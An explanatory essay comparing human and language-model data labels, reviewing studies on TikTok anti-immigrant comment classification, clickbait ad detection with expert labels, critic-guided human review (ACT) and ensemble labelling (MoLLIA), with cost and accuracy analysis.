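Language models make labels so cheap that the best use of human time may change. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compares human and machine labels in detail on a task that people find difficult, recognising hostility to immigrants in comments on German political parties' TikTok videos.

The researchers collected 467,660 comments and kept 277,902 after removing duplicates, comments in other languages and comments without real text. Llama 3.3, a language model, picked out 25,974 that concerned immigration. Six online workers labelled 5,000 of these. Three or six workers labelled each of 1,200 comments, and the majority label became the gold label. One worker labelled each of the other 3,800, which served as training data. GPT-5.2 labelled all 25,974.

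The researchers used these labels to train four small classifiers under seven conditions. In the four conditions limited to 530 labels, they started with 30 comments and added 50 in each of ten rounds, chosen either at random or by a selection method (entropy, BALD, Core-Set or BADGE). The table shows the costs they reported and the classifiers' macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hostile and other comments. Where a method selected the comments, the table gives the results for entropy.

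| Labels from | Training comments | Cost | Average F1 | Range across classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 530 random | $44 | 0.691 | 0.677–0.702 |
| People | 530 selected | $44 | 0.707 | 0.703–0.714 |
| People | 3,800 | $316 | 0.732 | 0.725–0.740 |
| GPT-5.2 | 530 random | $0.57 | 0.704 | 0.699–0.713 |
| GPT-5.2 | 530 selected | $0.57 | 0.706 | 0.677–0.720 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3,800 | $4.10 | 0.739 | 0.724–0.760 |
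| GPT-5.2 | 24,774 | $28 | 0.750 | 0.718–0.771 |

GPT-5.2's labels were about as useful as the same number of labels from the workers. Three of the four classifiers did better with all 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels than with 3,800 human labels. The fourth, german-bert, did worse (0.718 against 0.740), and also worse than with only 3,800 of GPT-5.2's labels, so adding machine labels doesn't always help. The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5, a model that anyone can download and run. Its labels for the full pool gave scores between 0.724 and 0.748, roughly equal overall to the scores from human labels.

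Selection made little difference. The next table gives the average F1 over all rounds, which favors methods that learn quickly as well as those that finish with a high score.

| Selection method | Human labels | GPT-5.2 labels | Qwen3.5 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.658 | 0.671 | 0.635 |
| BADGE | 0.655 | 0.661 | 0.627 |
| Random | 0.647 | 0.664 | 0.628 |
| BALD | 0.644 | 0.655 | 0.608 |
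| Core-Set | 0.635 | 0.635 | 0.603 |

Hakimi and colleagues conclude that no method reliably beat random choice. That is fair, but it slightly understates how well entropy did. Entropy beat random choice in eight of the twelve combinations of classifier and label source, tied in two and did worse in two. In the last round with human labels, it closed about two-fifths of the performance gap between 530 randomly chosen labels and all 3,800. But a project that used Core-Set would have done worse than with random choice, and nothing in the study would have shown beforehand which method to use.

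### What the human labels really cost

The reported price of a human label, 8.3 cents, is the total bill of $416 divided by 5,000 comments. But several workers labelled each of the 1,200 gold comments, so the six workers gave 8,150 answers in total. In the main round, they worked three hours each and gave 6,650 answers, at just under ten seconds per answer. Each of those answers cost about 4.3 cents, including the recruitment platform's fee. At this rate, the 3,800 training labels cost about $165 instead of $316, and 530 labels cost about $23 instead of $44. GPT-5.2's labels for the full pool then cost about a sixth as much as the 3,800 human labels, rather than an eleventh.

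The remaining $250 or so paid for the gold labels, including the workers' qualification test. Every condition needed them because they were the standard for comparing the classifiers. A project that needs both training and gold labels would have paid about $416 with human training labels and $280 with GPT-5.2's, a saving of a third. Most of that $280 would have gone to the gold labels.

These amounts leave out the time spent writing and testing instructions, and both worker pay and model prices will change. They also leave out the strain on the workers, who had to read hostile comments for hours. Hakimi and colleagues give this as another reason to use machine labels.

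### How the question affected the answers

In an early trial, the researchers asked ten workers whether comments were anti-immigrant. Agreement was very low, with a kappa of 0.175. The researchers then split the question in two, asking first whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and second whether it portrayed these groups negatively. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were "yes".

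Agreement was much higher with the two questions. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 when all six workers labelled the same comments and 0.43 in the main round, though part of the improvement may have come from recruiting new workers and dropping two after a qualification test. Most of the remaining disagreement concerned the second question. An independent expert relabelled 120 gold comments and agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them. The agreement rate was 96.3% where the workers had been unanimous and 71.8% where they had split, so the gold labels are least certain on the comments that people find hardest.

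The split also raised GPT-5.2's agreement with the gold labels from 77.3% to 84.4%. Of the 5,000 comments that the workers labelled, they marked 22.8% as hostile. GPT-5.2 marked 40.0% of the same comments as hostile when asked one question and 28.1% when asked two. The single question seems to have led it to count as hostile any negative comment that mentioned immigration, including criticism of a policy.

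With 3,800 labels, classifiers trained on the two-question labels scored 0.739 on average, and those trained on the one-question labels scored 0.706. The researchers write that machine labels have an advantage over human ones only when the question is split. Their results for the full pool don't support this, because both averages there (0.750 for two questions and 0.745 for one) were above the 0.732 for human labels. A well-designed question therefore matters most when labels are few, as they usually are with human annotators.

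Some mistakes remained even with the better question. People judged 33% of the comments about border control hostile, while GPT-5.2 judged 82% hostile and Qwen3.5 88%. Only 51 of the 5,000 comments were on this topic, so these mistakes hardly affected the overall scores, but they would matter a great deal to the people who wrote the comments.

The study covers one task in one language, and the annotators were online workers, not experts in political speech. They and the models saw each comment without its video, which sometimes made it ambiguous. The researchers also collected all the human labels in advance and revealed each one when a selection method chose that comment, so the experiment can't show whether selected comments took longer to label. GPT-5.2 had some influence on the gold labels because the researchers used its one-question answers to include more hostile comments in the human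 sample, although the workers then labelled every comment afresh. The most important limitation for active learning is that Llama had already removed nine-tenths of the comments from the pool.

### Selection pays when useful items are rare

Llama's filter was itself a form of selection. GPT-5.2 found 5,651 hostile comments in the filtered pool, or 22%. If the discarded comments contained almost none, as a check of 500 suggests, only about 2% of the full collection was hostile. A random sample of 530 comments would contain about 115 hostile ones if drawn from the filtered pool, but only about 11 if drawn from the full collection. The filter had therefore provided much of the potential benefit of selection before the four methods started.

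Advertising safety is a task where the useful items are rare. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe a method from Google for recognising problem advertisements such as clickbait, which makes up less than 1% of real traffic. It works like this:

1. A language model labels a very large collection of advertisements as clickbait or harmless.
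2. The system groups similar advertisements within each label and looks for places where a clickbait group overlaps a harmless one.
3. In each overlap, it finds pairs of advertisements that are very similar but have different labels.
4. Experts label these pairs. If there are too many, the system prefers pairs that cover more of the collection.
5. Half of the process is measurement: the system uses some of the expert labels to test the model and the rest to train it, then starts again.

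The rounds stop when the model agrees with the experts as closely as they agree with each other, or when it no longer improves. In the experiments, every model stopped improving before it reached the experts' level. The table compares models trained this way with models trained on about 100,000 labels from online workers, using kappa to measure agreement with the experts.

| Task | Model size (parameters) | 100,000 workers' labels | 250–450 expert labels | Experts with each other |
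|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 1.8 billion | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| | 3.25 billion | 0.36 | **0.56** | 0.81 |
| Harder | 1.8 billion | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| | 3.25 billion | 0.23 | **0.38** | 0.78 |

The smaller model did as well with a few hundred expert labels as with 100,000 non-expert labels, and the larger model did considerably better with the expert labels. In these experiments, the number of labels fell by a factor of 220 to 400. The factor of 10,000 in the title refers to larger models in Google's own products, for which Krause and Chang give no detailed results.

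They don't report costs either. If two experts judge each of 450 advertisements, they give 900 answers. Each of those answers could cost about 110 times as much as a worker's before the expert labels cost more in total.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from selection, because the two sets of labels differed in other ways. The workers' labels agreed only moderately with the experts' (kappa 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one), and about 5% of the workers' labels marked a problem advertisement, compared with 40% of the experts'. Experts did not label a random sample for comparison. At a rate of 1%, however, 450 random advertisements would contain four or five examples of clickbait, which is hardly enough to train on. Some selection was therefore necessary, though a simpler method might have worked as well.

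Choosing which items to label can also help when the aim is to measure something instead of training a classifier. In *Active Measurement* (Hamilton et al., 2025), a model predicts a value for every item, and people label a sample drawn with unequal but known probabilities. Because the probabilities are known, the system can correct for the uneven sampling and estimate the total without bias. In several measurement tasks, this gave smaller errors than the alternatives. An employer could use such a method to estimate how many of 10,000 applicants meet a standard without needing a correct label for each one.

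### Sending only doubtful machine labels to people

People can also share the labeling with a cheaper model. In Annotation with Critical Thinking (ACT), which Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *ACT as Human*, a language model labels every item, and a second model (or the same one again) estimates the probability that each label is wrong. People then review the labels most likely to be wrong, as many as the budget allows. This reverses skeptical learning, where the model checks the person's labels.

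Lin and colleagues tested ACT on six public datasets, using GPT-4o as both annotator and critic. They trained a smaller model on the resulting labels and measured its accuracy. The table shows their results with one of the two best training methods.

| Task | Labels reviewed by people | All machine labels | ACT | All human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car models | 10% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 87.9% |
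| Everyday objects | 12% | 81.6% | 87.7% | 88.7% |
| Emotions in tweets | 18% | 79.0% | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Types of clothing | 22% | 82.9% | 89.7% | 93.0% |
| Questions about medical scans | 30% | 61.0% | 67.7% | 67.8% |
| Irony in tweets | 34% | 60.7% | 68.5% | 70.2% |

On five of the six tasks, the smaller model came within two percentage points of one trained entirely on human labels, while people reviewed between a tenth and a third of the items. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model would probably make fewer mistakes and leave people less to review.

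How the system trains on such a mixture matters. One option is to choose labels for review at random, with a higher probability for doubtful ones, and give each correction more weight the less likely its review was. Suppose there are 10,000 machine labels, a budget of 1,000 reviews and an average estimated error of 20%. A label with an estimated error of 90% has a 45% chance of review, and one with an estimated error of 10% has a 5% chance. If a person corrects the second label, the correction counts 20 times, because it also represents 19 similar labels that nobody reviewed.

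On average, this removes the effect of the machine's mistakes, but a few corrections with huge weights can make training unstable. For the car models, this approach reached only 11.5% accuracy. ACT's better methods concentrate human review on the most doubtful labels, so nearly every reviewed label had a high chance of being chosen and needs little extra weight. In the simplest of these methods, people review only the labels whose doubt is above a threshold.

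If people review only the labels that fall below a confidence threshold, they won't see a wrong label that the critic is confident is right. Hakimi and colleagues found a related problem in the classifiers they trained. Between 11% and 30% of the mistakes made by classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels had a confidence above 0.9, compared with 2–14% for classifiers trained on human labels. A system that sent only low-confidence predictions to people would therefore miss more of the mistakes made by the classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels. Also reviewing a small random sample of the labels the critic trusts would at least show how common mistakes are among them.

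For each dataset, Lin and colleagues set the review budget equal to GPT-4o's actual error rate, which they could calculate because they had the correct labels. A new project would have to estimate this rate from a human-labelled sample. Lin and colleagues recommend also using such a sample to choose the models. They suggest the most accurate as annotator and the second most accurate as critic, because a different model usually found errors better than the annotator did.

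The savings in human time are also likely to be smaller than the table's figures. The datasets' own labels stood in for human reviewers, so the simulated reviewers never made mistakes or accepted a wrong suggestion. Doubtful items may also take longer to review. If each one takes three times as long as an average item, reviewing 34% of the dataset takes about as long as labelling all of it.

### Replacing the annotators altogether

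Qi and colleagues' system, MoLLIA, combines the answers of five small language models and sends no items to people during training. The table compares the accuracy of its labels with that of the models on their own and of a simple vote.

| Dataset | Single models | Vote of all five | MoLLIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 78–83% | 82% | 89% |
| Film reviews | 88–95% | 94% | 95% |
| Types of question | 49–77% | 73% | 80% |
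| Medical abstracts | 62–73% | 68% | 78% |

The vote was less accurate than the best single model on all four datasets, because the weaker models often outvoted it. MoLLIA did better than both, although on film reviews it barely improved on the best model. The best model varied by dataset, so a project would still need some labelled items to identify it.

About a fifth of the labels for questions and medical abstracts were still wrong. The system reduces the effect of these errors in two ways. It gives less weight to labels that conflict with the classifier's predictions, and it penalises the classifier for choosing any category to which all five language models give a probability below 0.1%. Ruling out a category is often easier than identifying the right one, and these exclusions were almost never wrong. In the researchers' tests, the exclusions contributed more to the result than the reduced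 weights did.

The description "human-free" is slightly overstated, because MoLLIA starts with 50 labelled items and Qi and colleagues also used each dataset's validation set to check the part that combines the answers. These sets contain between 452 and 29,672 labelled items, which a new project would not have.

When machine labels are good enough to train on, it will usually make more sense to label everything and save careful selection for the questions that go to people. Active learning reduces the number of labels needed, but a machine label takes only some computing time. In the TikTok study, labelling 530 comments with GPT-5.2 cost 57 cents and labelling the whole pool cost $28, and three of the four classifiers did best with the whole pool.

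### Labels that only a person can supply

Some labels record a fact about the person who gives them, such as where the students in Trento had been that morning, or which of two good applicants a hiring expert would rather invite. A language model can often predict these answers well, but nobody can tell whether a prediction is right until the person has answered. Similarly, a model can only propose a label when the person has not yet settled what the category means, as when an employer has not decided how to treat career changers.

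In other cases, the person knows something the file doesn't contain. A doctor who has examined the patient, or an expert who has met the applicant, can give a label that no model could infer from the recorded data. Giving the model the missing information would remove this advantage, but that isn't always possible or lawful.

Every project also needs gold labels, because comparing one model's labels with another's can't reveal a mistake that both make. Measuring overall accuracy takes only a small number. If a model is right about 85% of the time, a random sample of 196 items estimates its accuracy to within about five percentage points, and 544 items to within three. At ten seconds per item, labeling the smaller sample takes 33 minutes and the larger one 91.

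However, a serious error in a small group may not show up in an overall figure. A random sample of 196 TikTok comments would contain about two on border control, far too few to reveal that GPT-5.2 flagged these comments more than twice as often as people did. Sampling each topic separately solves this problem but requires more labels. Labeling 50 comments from each of the 22 topics that Hakimi and colleagues identified, 1,100 in total, would take people about three hours.
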